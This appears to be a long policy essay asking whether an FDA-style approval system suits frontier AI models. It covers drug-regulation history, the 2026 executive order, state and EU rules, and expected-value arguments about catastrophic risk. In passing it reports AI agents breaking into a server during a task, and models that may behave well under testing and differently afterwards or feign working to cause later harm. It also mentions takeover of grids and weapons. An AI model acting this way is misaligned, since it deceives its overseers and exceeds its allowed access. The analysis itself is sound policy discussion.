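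### AIDS patients and accelerated approval

If officials delay because the victims of delay are invisible, they should speed up when those victims become visible. The AIDS epidemic tested this prediction. Patients knew their diagnosis and which drugs they wanted, and they expected to die soon. They picketed the FDA's headquarters, disrupted research conferences and smuggled unapproved drugs from Mexico. They argued that a dying person would accept risks that the agency normally refused. Henninger writes that press coverage, which had long favoured caution, began to support the patients.

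The agency responded by clearing AZT, the first AIDS drug, within two years of the discovery that it worked against the virus, although the drug was highly toxic. It also developed accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit while it completes the trials meant to confirm them. In 1996 the FDA told Congress that it had approved five of the six antiviral drugs then in use against AIDS before any other country's regulator did.

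This supports the mechanism critics describe, but it counts against the idea that regulators always lean toward delay. It also suggests that organised patients get faster decisions than unorganised ones. People who would have a heart attack in 1976 could not demonstrate for beta-blockers in 1975, because they did not know they would need them.

Congress has changed too, although not consistently. *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues* (Brennan, 2016) describes a Senate hearing at which the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, called on the FDA to approve an experimental drug. Schmidt did not mention this kind of pressure. Other committees still investigated approvals. FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee* covers a hearing on whether the FDA had relied on a fraudulent trial when it approved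 the antibiotic Ketek. PharmTech's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under Scrutiny* reports that congressional investigators later examined how FDA staff had worked with Biogen on Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the agency approved on questionable evidence over the objections of some of its own offices.

Political pressure on the FDA has also shifted back and forth between speed and caution. *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform* (2008) recalls the outcry over HIV that led to faster reviews in the 1990s, and describes a later drive to make treatment as risk-free as possible. A former FDA official complained in The Washington Times (2008) that members of Congress had once attacked slow reviews and now attacked the agency for being too close to industry. He expected officials to avoid bold approvals as a result. This supports the view that officials respond to blame,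 but it means that whether they lean toward delay or approval depends on which mistake Congress is angry about at the time.

### User fees and deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 changed the incentives more deliberately. In return for the companies' fees, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would reach decisions, so anyone could count how often it failed to decide on time.

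Reviews did get faster. The FDA testified in 1996 that, according to the audit office, its review and approval times had fallen dramatically and were shorter than Britain's by 1994. But the auditors' findings included the period before the fees began, so the law can't explain all of the improvement. Some of it probably came from more money for reviewers. If extra staff could shorten the delays, part of the earlier slowness was due to a shortage of people rather than fear.

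*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known attempt to estimate the benefit. It compares the value of getting drugs sooner with the harm done by drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. It estimates that the law was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to companies and consumers together, a gain equivalent to saving 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Its "extreme upper bound" for the harm is about 56,000 life-years, so on these figures the benefits were at least three times the harm.

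If each death meant the loss of ten life-years, the benefit would equal 18,000 to 31,000 deaths avoided, close to the low end of Gieringer's estimate for a decade of delay. That is moderately good evidence that the FDA was too slow before 1992. However, Philipson and colleagues converted money into life-years, using approval dates, withdrawal dates and sales, rather than counting survivors. Their method is therefore open to the old objection to Peltzman that sales are a poor measure of health. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says the FDA would reject any drug whose evidence was as weak as the evidence about the FDA's own policies. It also notes that the study combined all classes of drugs and included only American sales.

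The upper bound may be less extreme than it sounds, because it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. A single withdrawn drug could also exceed it. Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, and one estimate is that it had led to 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease, about half of them fatal. Even at two life-years lost per death, the lower figure implies a loss of about 88,000 life-years. But little of that harm belongs in an estimate of the effect of deadlines, because large trials were needed to establish the danger, and a few more months of review would probably not have revealed it.

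Vioxx also shows a gap in the incentive theory, because some victims of wrongful approval are as hard to identify as the victims of delay. Thalidomide caused rare and striking birth defects, so doctors could trace them to the drug. Heart attacks are very common, so when a painkiller such as Vioxx causes one, the family cannot be sure that the drug was responsible. Families face the same uncertainty when a drug does nothing and patients die of the illness it was supposed to treat.

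### The FDA's speed today

According to Wardell, the United States was the 51st country to approve rifampin, an important tuberculosis drug, and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. But the FDA is now often the first to approve a drug. The five Latin American countries discussed earlier approved cancer drugs two to three years after the FDA did.

KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* reports that the agency went further in February 2026, making one clinical trial the default requirement instead of two, and that a new programme for priority drugs aims for reviews of one to two months. FDA leaders say the change to one trial will cut costs without compromising safety or efficacy.

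Faster approval leaves more questions to studies done after a drug goes on sale, and companies often fall behind on them. KFF found almost 600 such studies behind schedule in August 2026, covering nearly 350 products. Some delays have harmless explanations, and a government spokesperson warned against treating a late study as proof of a safety problem. But a company can keep selling its drug while a required study is unfinished, so it has little reason to hurry. FDA experts opposed approving Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases, partly because safety data were limited. The agency approved it in 2021 and ordered a study of 300 patients, but the company had enrolled 21 by late 2025. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug probably or possibly caused.

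The FDA still refuses drugs that outsiders think it should approve, but it does not lean toward delay in every case. Its record since 1992 is hard to reconcile with the idea that veto power gives a regulator a fixed bias toward delay.

### Would an AI regulator lean the same way?

Like the FDA, an AI regulator would be more likely to be blamed for a harmful approval than for a harmful delay. If someone used a model it had approved to help shut down a hospital network, reporters and congressional committees would want to know who had approved it. Patients who missed a diagnosis because a better model came out six months late would not know that the delay had harmed them.

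An AI regulator would face much stronger pressure against delay than Schmidt did. Drug companies lobbied against delay too, but he recalled in his FDA interview that the White House had left him alone and that he had complete authority over the agency's decisions. Nobody has given an AI regulator that independence. The White House dropped the idea of an FDA for AI within about a day of Hassett's remark, and technology executives could take their objections directly to the president. Rivalry with China also makes the harm from delay easier to see. Officials who held up a model could expect to hear how many months of the American lead they had used up, whereas nobody could tell Schmidt how many people had died that week for lack of a drug.

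This pressure would not necessarily help the patients in the critics' argument. Companies would push hardest for the models that earn the most or matter most to the race with China. A specialised medical model with a small market might wait as long as a drug that attracts little attention.

An American AI regulator set up in 2026 would therefore probably lean toward release, at least at first. A disaster could change that quickly. Kefauver's drug bill had little support until the thalidomide news, then became law within months. An agency that Congress created after an AI catastrophe, with a full veto and hostile committees watching it, would have much the same reasons to delay as the FDA did in the 1970s. The export controls on Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 are smaller-scale evidence of this.

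Congress could limit the bias toward delay in advance with the measures that worked for drugs, such as outside advisers, paid reviewers and deadlines. But Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market only because she could keep restarting the FDA's 60-day clock. A strict 30-day limit on AI reviews would prevent years of needless delay, but it would also prevent an examiner from restarting the clock as she did.

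## How far review of AI models resembles drug approval

AI regulators could fear blame as much as the FDA did in the 1970s and still cause little delay if they had no access to the models, no useful tests for them or no power to reject them. So whether the evidence from drug approval applies to AI also depends on how companies build models and what the law lets officials do.

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft circulated in January 2024, Carpenter considered how well approval regulation, which he defines as compulsory tests combined with a veto, would suit AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) developed the essay into a conference paper, *An FDA for AI?*, and reached much the same conclusions. Both works examine only what an approval system needs to function and leave aside whether drug approval has been good for patients.

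### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter's list comes from medicines, where the system has had most of a century to develop:

- The regulator can say exactly what the product is.
- She knows which firms make it.
- She can see that a firm is developing a product, and can check that the firm has run the tests she required and what the results were.
- She knows what kinds of harm to look for, and can count cases and estimate how likely each harm is.
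- The industry has few enough firms to supervise, and other people, such as doctors and insurers, help to enforce the rules.

### The product and its makers

In drug law, the product is a molecule that stays the same after approval. Researchers can combine results from thousands of patients because all of them took the same thing.

A model changes much more easily than a drug. Its developer or a customer can change how dangerous it is by training it further on new data, which is called fine-tuning, or by connecting it to software that lets it act on its own. The regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. Counting too few would let dangerous models escape examination, but counting too many, Carpenter warns, would spread the staff's attention so thinly that they miss real dangers.

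The US government now faces this problem because the executive order of June 2026 applies only to "covered frontier models" and leaves officials to define them. Ferren and Nguyen comment separately on the order in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen considers the definition the order's most important provision and the hardest to carry out. He writes that a model that looks unremarkable in a laboratory test could become a powerful hacking tool once someone builds it into an automated system.

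Unreleased AI models also pose risks that unapproved drugs mostly do not. Hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, or build a similar one. The developer's own work can also cause harm. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's server were working on a task for OpenAI, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to cover large training runs, or even the operation of large data centres.

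Frontier models meet the condition about known producers best, at least for now. Few companies can afford to train one, and training takes so much computing power that the firms supplying the computers could notice it even if the developer told nobody. Carpenter and Ezell list several things that could change this. Cheaper training methods would let smaller organisations train such models. Developers sometimes publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which lets anyone modify the model. Businesses that build services on another company's model make decisions that affect its safety, but often lack the information to test it properly.

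Regulators know far less about AI companies than about banks, which Carpenter also uses for comparison. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and they see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter.

Foreign developers are a further difficulty. A drug company that wants American customers needs American approval, and insurers generally won't pay for a medicine that lacks it. A model released abroad can reach American users, or attack American computers, without approval. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement on minimum standards would matter much more for AI than for drugs. They also mention that European countries long had looser drug approval than the United States but moved towards the American standard, which is some evidence against the fear that countries would compete to have the weakest rules.

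### The tests

When a company tests a drug on people in the United States, the FDA has a file on the drug, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about the trial. AI companies mostly test their models in private. Nguyen writes that only the laboratories building frontier models can see what the models can do.

Companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators use on banks, and argue that both are weak because testers look for dangers they have already imagined. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none assumed a severe enough fall in house prices. Models might also learn in training to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Carpenter knew of no financial regulator that made a stress test a condition for releasing a product,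 so stress tests would not provide a ready-made approval system either.

Frontier models fall furthest short on the condition that harms can be counted. Doctors know that many drugs damage the liver, and they can detect the damage, count the cases and estimate the risk for the next patient. Nobody has a comparable list of known harms for AI, and some of its harms may never have happened before or may spread from one user to many. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI, along with the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions.

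Carpenter suggests a partial solution. The FDA often approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to learn whether patients live longer. Officials could likewise measure a stand-in for a model's danger, such as how easily a tester can get it to break its own rules. In one experiment he describes, a program often got a model to do this in fewer than twenty attempts. But a stand-in can mislead. Researchers still dispute whether some of the drugs approved this way have the expected benefits, and nobody has enough experience of serious harm from AI to check whether the stand-in predicts it.

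### Trying parts of the system

Despite these problems, Carpenter does not reject approval for AI. He and Ezell write that the problems are not an "impossibility result", because the missing conditions could develop, as they did for medicines. The 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but it gained a veto over new drugs in 1938, only after scientists had learned to measure poisoning in animals. FDA staff had developed much of the method for judging whether drugs work before Congress required proof of efficacy in 1962.

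He suggests that governments could start with registration, requiring developers to tell officials which models they are building and perhaps disclose some test results. Officials could then learn how useful the information is, what each further requirement would add, how much of a burden it would impose, and how often companies build models without registering. They would know only about the violations they caught, which would give them a minimum figure.

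Carpenter also conjectures that AI rules would be easier to repeal than drug rules, though he says this needs more research. Drug companies, laboratories and medical professions have organised their work around the FDA for decades, and nothing similar exists around AI. Ease of repeal matters because opponents of AI review often fear that a small agency would grow and never go away. The FDA's history gives some reason to doubt the conjecture, since the 1962 proof-of-efficacy rule is still in force after six decades of criticism.

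Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by trial and error has a drawback, since the first serious mistake might be very hard to recover from if the worst predictions about AI are right. Someone who takes those predictions seriously would want a strict rule from the start, even though officials would have to enforce it before they had good tests.

### What critics make of the differences

Opponents of AI review can use the same list to argue that an FDA for AI would be worse than the FDA. Waiting for a drug trial can be worthwhile because the trial shows whether the drug works. Waiting for tests of an AI model would teach the public almost nothing if the tests reveal little about how the model will behave after release. Neil Chilson makes a related point in Out of Control, writing that a demand for models to be "proven safe" sounds comforting until one asks what safety means.

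This is a good argument against a general certificate of safety, but a weaker one against a narrower test. Officials can measure whether a model finds flaws in software, the ability that worried the White House in 2026, even if they cannot list everything else it might do.

Chilson's other main argument is that AI models have short lives, which he puts at 10 to 15 months. How much a delay would matter depends on how the review works. Suppose a company releases a new model every year and officials hold each one for a month. Customers use the previous model while they wait, so they lose one month of the new model's improvement over the old one. After ten years, customers would still be only one month behind if the company could work on the next model during each review, but ten months behind if it had to wait for each decision before starting the next model.

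A year-long review would be much more damaging. Models would be out of date by the time they reached the market, and some companies would not submit theirs at all, which would be the AI equivalent of drug loss. Even short reviews could have a similar effect if officials treated every significant update as a new product, because a company could then be waiting for approval nearly all the time.

### Approval as a source of information

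Supporters of an FDA-like system reply that the testing itself is the main benefit. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is based on discussions among former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and its central claim is that the FDA's greatest contribution is knowledge. Companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they needed evidence to sell them, and the FDA then made much of that evidence available to doctors and researchers. The agency also publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's.

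The institute thinks AI is now about as opaque as medicines were before the FDA, and that red-teaming does not fix this because each company chooses its own methods and looks only for dangers. It also wants evidence of benefits. Officials can't judge whether a product's benefits outweigh its harms if nobody has measured the benefits. Both sides of the AI debate need this evidence, including opponents of review who say that delay would cause deaths.

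The beta-blocker trials partly support the institute's argument. Without large trials, doctors would not have known that timolol prevented deaths after a heart attack, or that some other beta-blockers probably did not. But a government institute ran the large American trial, not a company seeking approval, and the FDA itself stopped Squibb's study of aspirin. A veto is one way to obtain evidence, but it can also prevent studies that would provide it. Governments could pay for some of the evidence, or require companies to publish it, without delaying any release.

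Supporters doubt that companies will provide enough information voluntarily. After some companies had broken earlier promises, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies", according to Noema. Carpenter and Ezell explain why a veto is more effective than a request. A drug company's profits depend on its newest products, so it has a strong incentive to keep the agency's trust. That incentive could be even stronger in AI, where a company would need approval for a new model every year or so.

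The supporters disagree about what officials should examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) mainly uses medical devices as a comparison for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It describes the FDA's practice of following a product from its design until after it goes on sale as a promising approach. According to Carpenter, the paper calls for regulators to have strong powers to demand evidence from both the developers of these models and the companies that use them.

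AI Now believes the FDA's methods suit finished applications much better than foundation models. Officials can test whether a tool that reads X-rays finds tumours, but they cannot do the same for a model with unlimited uses. For foundation models, AI Now thinks the rules that protect the financial system as a whole may be a better guide. It would still require developers to document these models, including their training data.

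AI Now's position is easier to reconcile with Carpenter's list, because an application has a definite purpose and harms that officials can count. The position also weakens the comparison with patients who died waiting for drugs, since many diagnostic AI tools already go through the FDA, whatever Congress decides about frontier models.

### What the current rules allow

The closest American equivalent to drug review for frontier models is the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs officials to create a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as covered. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days, and may work with it to choose "trusted partners", such as operators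 of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

Taking part is voluntary. The order sets no standard that a model must meet and gives officials no power to stop a release because of what they find. It therefore lacks both powers in Carpenter's definition.

News reports, such as Mitchell (2026), *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, usually describe the 30 days as a wait before release. The order itself counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners. It does not fix how long those partners have the model before everyone else does. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days, but the company would decide how long. If the company were still preparing the model during the government's 30 days, the review might cause no delay.

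Ferren writes that the final order shortened the 90-day review in the draft Trump declined to sign in May, but otherwise kept much of that draft's structure. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, while Mitchell's headline describes the final one as scaled back.

David Sacks overstated the order when he claimed that it "expressly forbids" licensing. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but a later section preserves the powers that government departments already have under other laws. Officials can't use the order to create a licensing system, but they can still use those existing powers, as they did that summer when they imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Those controls were stricter than anything in the order and had no published test or deadline.

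Companies may also feel they have little choice about the voluntary part. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates a review period managed by the government. Ferren expects American companies to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later. He doubts the review will achieve much for long, because other developers may soon match the models' hacking abilities and many organisations are slow to fix known flaws.

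California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026), though a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Both states can fine companies that break the rules, but developers do not need permission to release a model.

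The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power, but they use it mainly after release. Developers must document their general-purpose models. For the most capable ones, they must also notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them. The Commission can demand information and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers are closer to the one Congress created in 1906 to remove medicines from the market than to the FDA's modern power to block them before sale. The Act is stricter about AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, which must pass an assessment before they go on the market.

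| Rule | What a company must do before release | Can officials block release? | Wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | Animal studies and, usually, three phases of human trials | Yes | Two to three years around 1990; one to two months is the goal for some priority drugs now |
| Draft order, May 2026 | Nothing compulsory | No | Up to 90 days, if the company takes part |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, if the company takes part |
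| Export controls, summer 2026 | No published requirement | Yes, in practice | Weeks, with no fixed limit |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | No | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan | No | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; test the most capable ones | No, but they can restrict or withdraw a model later | None |

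### Waiting for a decision and waiting for tests

The 30 days in the June order cover only the government's examination, so the FDA's review of a drug is the fairer comparison. The FDA now aims to finish that review in one to two months for some priority drugs, which is close to the order's 30 days. The 10 to 15 years that opponents quote for a new drug is more than a hundred times as long as the order's period, but most of those years go into research and trials.

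Carpenter and Ezell argue that the burden of drug approval comes mainly from the experiments the agency requires, and much less from its decision. The requirement also makes companies test more than they otherwise would, so the burden and the benefit have largely the same source. The number of days allowed for review is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI rule would slow companies down. If a rule required only tests that companies already run, it would add little more than the time officials took to read the results, but any new tests would also take time to run.

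How long review takes depends on what the rule requires a company to prove. Officials can measure a model's hacking ability without following anyone for years, but proving that a model improves people's health would take much longer. Many models would be obsolete before the end of a trial as long as the Norwegian timolol study. An AI law that copied the 1962 requirement to prove efficacy and applied it to every frontier model would therefore justify most of Chilson's fears about delay. No American AI rule in force does this, and neither Hassett nor Hinton asked for it.

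## Individual drug harms and correlated AI harms

Even a short review delays access to something useful, so supporters of AI rules need a reason to accept that loss. Some of them agree with the critics that excessive caution in medicine has killed large numbers of patients. They still want AI developers to slow down, because an AI failure could kill people in a way that a bad drug cannot.

### Writers who accept the medical evidence

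Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, holds both views. On his former blog, Slate Star Codex, he complained that Americans could not get amisulpride, an antipsychotic that European doctors had used successfully for twenty years. He suggested that the FDA approve any medicine that Europe had already approved, or at least review it very quickly, and expected this to bring in dozens of proven drugs at almost no cost.

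He was harsher about institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. The Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* quotes his estimate that the boards save a handful of people a year and kill 10,000 to 100,000 by delaying better treatment. "If this were a medication, I would not prescribe it," he concluded. The essay describes the same pattern at the FDA. After a disaster, officials set up a review process, and when another disaster happens anyway, everyone decides the process was too lax.

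In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), a post on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked why he should not reason about AI the same way. He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that opponents of nuclear power felt sure they were saving the world but instead made it depend on fossil fuels. Alexander agreed about nuclear power but thought AI could fail differently. "All other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways," he wrote, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work and wait until it could do the most damage, by which time there could be millions of such AIs.

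He saw this answer as weak because opponents of every technology argue that theirs is the exception. So he added an argument about how much is at stake, using the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much money to risk on a favourable bet. He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who guesses coin flips correctly 75 per cent of the time, and who doubles or loses whatever he stakes. If he stakes everything each time, he will have about $7,500 on average after five flips, but there is a 76 per cent chance that he will have nothing. If he follows the Kelly criterion and stakes half each time, he will have only about $3,000 on average, but he will never go broke.

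Alexander considers science and technology very good bets, and counts thalidomide and leaded petrol among the losses from which society mostly recovered. But he thinks developing a technology that could destroy the world is like staking everything on one bet. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, some people will die in accidents and the rest will prosper. With ten technologies like AI and the same odds, humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

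The even odds are only an illustration, but they account for much of the example's persuasiveness. If each of the ten technologies had a 1 per cent chance of ending in disaster, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all. If each had a one in a million chance, humanity would almost certainly survive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for many years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, argues in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Time, 2023) that if people get superhuman AI wrong once, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". He thinks making it safe could easily take thirty years. He was not writing about medicines, but his point bears on how drug regulation developed, because people were still alive to change the law after the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters.

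Yudkowsky cares about what people lose by waiting. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written with Nate Soares, he recalls spending several years trying to bring such AI about as quickly as possible. He and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if nobody ever built it, but they think that people who rush will lose the benefits too.

Other critics of the FDA have not said that AI is an exception. The economist Alex Tabarrok is one of the agency's best-known critics. In *AI and the FDA* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he discusses AI as a source of new medicines that the FDA may be too slow to approve. He doesn't discuss whether the models themselves are dangerous.

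### How the harms differ

Safety advocates reply that AI differs from drugs in the size of the worst case, how correlated its failures are, whether the people at risk consent, and how easily mistakes can be undone.

The clearest difference between drug harms and AI harms is their potential size. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects, and Vioxx may have killed 44,000 to 70,000 people. A drug mainly harms the people who take it, which limits the toll. Some safety advocates think AI could kill everyone. Carpenter's more specific examples are AI taking control of transport or electricity grids, developing and releasing a biological weapon, or seizing existing weapons, including nuclear ones. He asks how the damage from each would be distributed, but nobody has the data to answer that.

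Harms are correlated when they tend to occur together. If a heart drug turns out to be dangerous, an unrelated antibiotic is no more likely to be dangerous. Patients harmed by the same drug usually fall ill at different times, and doctors may notice the early cases. But thousands of businesses can build services on the same AI model, so one hidden flaw could affect all of them on the same day. Models from different companies may also share flaws if the companies train them in similar ways.

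Consent matters because patients can agree to take a risk, as the AIDS activists of 1988 were asking to do. Some defenders of a right to self-medication argue that an official who forbids a drug to a willing patient is responsible for the patient's death, while a company that sells a dangerous drug to an informed buyer is not responsible for the buyer's. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice also accepts some risk. However, if a stranger uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients have not agreed to that risk.

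This difference could matter to libertarians, who make up many of the opponents of AI rules. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is by someone who grew up on the libertarian lesson that all government rests on violence, but who now sees an important distinction between two kinds of violence. A person can oppose laws that protect adults from their own choices and still support laws that protect bystanders.

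Drug law also protects people who did not agree to the risk, though, such as the children whom thalidomide injured. If an AI rule delays a useful treatment, the patients who need it have not agreed to the delay either.

The last difference is whether officials can undo a mistake. The FDA can order a drug off the market, so its approvals are reversible in practice, as Carpenter points out, though too late for patients already injured. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it even faster, as Anthropic did with two models in the summer of 2026. But a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights or a thief has copied them. Nobody would think of withdrawing the AI that Alexander fears, because it would seem to be working well.

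Reversibility therefore varies more among AI models than between AI and drugs. If officials can detect a model's harm early and stop its use, they have the same reason to allow it quickly as they do for a drug they can withdraw.

### Equal averages and unequal disasters

Suppose that a regulator oversees a hundred products, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people. If the products fail independently, the expected toll is

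100 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10,000 deaths

Now suppose all hundred share a hidden flaw, so that either all are safe or all fail. The chance of failure is still 1 per cent, but a failure would kill a million people, so the expected death toll is again 10,000.

| Outcome | Independent products | Products with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 to 30,000 people die | 62% | 0% |
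| 40,000 or more people die | 2% | 1% |
| A million people die | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

(The outcome in the last row is also part of the row above it, and the percentages are rounded.)

Only the products with the shared flaw could realistically kill a million people, and they are also the ones most likely to look safe. If the 1 per cent is a yearly risk, they have an 82 per cent chance of killing nobody for twenty years, and a regulator with that record could easily conclude that the rules were too strict. The independent products would almost certainly kill someone within five years, and officials could then withdraw the dangerous one, look for similar faults in the others, and get better at testing.

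Correlated harms are worse than independent harms with the same expected toll only if a million deaths at once are worse than a hundred separate disasters that kill 10,000 people each. Someone who counts every life equally and cares only about the expected toll would see no difference. The million deaths at once are probably worse, since a sudden disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments, and people who survive a small one can prepare for the next. But a world of eight billion people would recover from a million deaths. The argument from correlation is much stronger if nobody survives, because nobody could then learn from the mistake or rebuild, and no later generations would be born.

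Alexander's gambling example depends on the same judgment. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the Kelly criterion suits a gambler who cares equally about each doubling of his money. If he cared equally about each dollar, he should stake everything every time, even though he would probably end up with nothing. The example will therefore convince only people who already think that losing everything is far worse than losing half.

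Another reader pointed out that AI research is a series of bets, since developers can build one model, see how it turns out, and then decide whether to build a more powerful one. A third reader argued that refusing to develop AI at all would be the all-or-nothing choice. These are good objections to a permanent ban but weaker ones to pre-release review, which is one way to examine the result of each bet before making a larger one.

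### How much delay a catastrophe would justify

The critics compare the deaths that delay causes with the deaths that caution prevents, and that comparison can include catastrophes. A delay is worth the deaths it causes if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × lives at stake > deaths from the delay

Suppose that a delay leads to 100,000 deaths, the toll that critics often claim for beta-blockers, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The probability has to fall by at least

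100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125

which is 0.00125 percentage points, or one chance in 80,000.

| Deaths from the delay | Where the figure comes from | Smallest fall that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Beta-blockers, counted from firm proof, at most | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 20,000 | Beta-blockers, counted from the practolol trial, at most | 1 in 400,000 |
| 100,000 | The popular toll for beta-blockers | 1 in 80,000 |
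| 102 million | The worldwide estimate for the efficacy rule | 1 in 78 |

These numbers are small, except for the last. Someone who thinks that reviewing AI models would lower the risk of extinction by one in a thousand could accept the popular toll for beta-blockers without changing their mind about review, and evidence that the real toll was much lower would not change it either. This is why Alexander can agree with the FDA's critics about drugs and disagree with them about AI.

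The rule does not justify every review, however. It counts only the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, which equals the probability without any review multiplied by the share of catastrophes that the review would prevent. If the probability without review is 1 per cent, a review that prevents one catastrophe in 800 justifies a delay that causes up to 100,000 deaths. If the probability is one in a million, even a perfect review justifies no more than 8,000. However great the danger, a review that holds a model for 30 days and then lets the company release it unchanged prevents nothing, unless people use the 30 days to prepare.

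Longer delays need much stronger reasons. Yudkowsky's thirty-year halt is about 365 times as long as the 30 days in the June 2026 order. If earlier AI would have saved a million lives a year, an illustrative figure, the halt would lead to 30 million deaths. To offset those deaths, it would have to reduce the probability of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points.

Counting life-years instead of deaths strengthens the case for caution. Patients who die waiting for a heart drug are mostly old, while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. If each patient loses 10 years and each victim of the catastrophe loses 40, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe needed to justify 100,000 deaths from delay is only a quarter as large, about one in 320,000.

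### Imagined disasters

With eight billion lives in the calculation, almost any frightening story can justify a delay. Carpenter warns against this reasoning, writing that a war game ending in the destruction of the world doesn't mean the government should adopt the strictest rules. In a footnote he describes the naive approach, in which an analyst assigns an infinite or massive loss to a single imagined event and finds that the risks of AI outweigh any benefit. He thinks anyone who imagines the worst case should also consider how people would respond to it.

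A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave two more examples of the problem. Physicists might have cancelled the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case an experiment destroyed the universe, and engineers might have abandoned radio in case hostile aliens heard it.

The rule gives sensible answers to questions like these if the probabilities are small enough. Alexander supposes that the first person to try vaccination ran a 0.000000001 per cent risk of creating a germ that killed everybody. Multiplied by 8 billion lives, that is 0.08 expected deaths, so the rule would not have justified a delay that led to even one death. But nobody can distinguish a risk of one in 80,000 from a risk of one in 80 million by reasoning alone. Researchers can detect a drug side effect that strikes one patient in a hundred by observing hundreds of patients, but they cannot measure the risk of an AI catastrophe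 this way because there is only one world to observe.

Critics of regulation can misuse the rule too. Mike Sinn's total of 10.7 billion deaths from delayed medical research exceeds the 8 billion people now alive. An official who weighed one number against the other could not justify the delay even if it were certain to prevent human extinction. That comparison would be unfair, because only Sinn's total includes future patients. If she counted future generations on both sides, the loss from extinction would be much greater, and the rule would again favour caution even when the probability of extinction is tiny.

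AI might also lower the risk of other catastrophes. One of Alexander's readers compared a one-in-a-million chance of a killer AI with a 10 per cent chance that nuclear war destroys civilisation within a century. On those numbers, a delay could increase the total risk if AI made nuclear war even slightly less likely. The calculation should therefore use the change in the chance of catastrophe from any cause, which is even harder to estimate.

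Carpenter doesn't conclude that people should stop imagining disasters. He compares the problem with insurance. An insurer estimates its losses from how often accidents happen and how much each one costs, which requires knowing what could go wrong. Disaster insurers know this about hurricanes, but nobody knows it about AI. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a milder problem, in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities.

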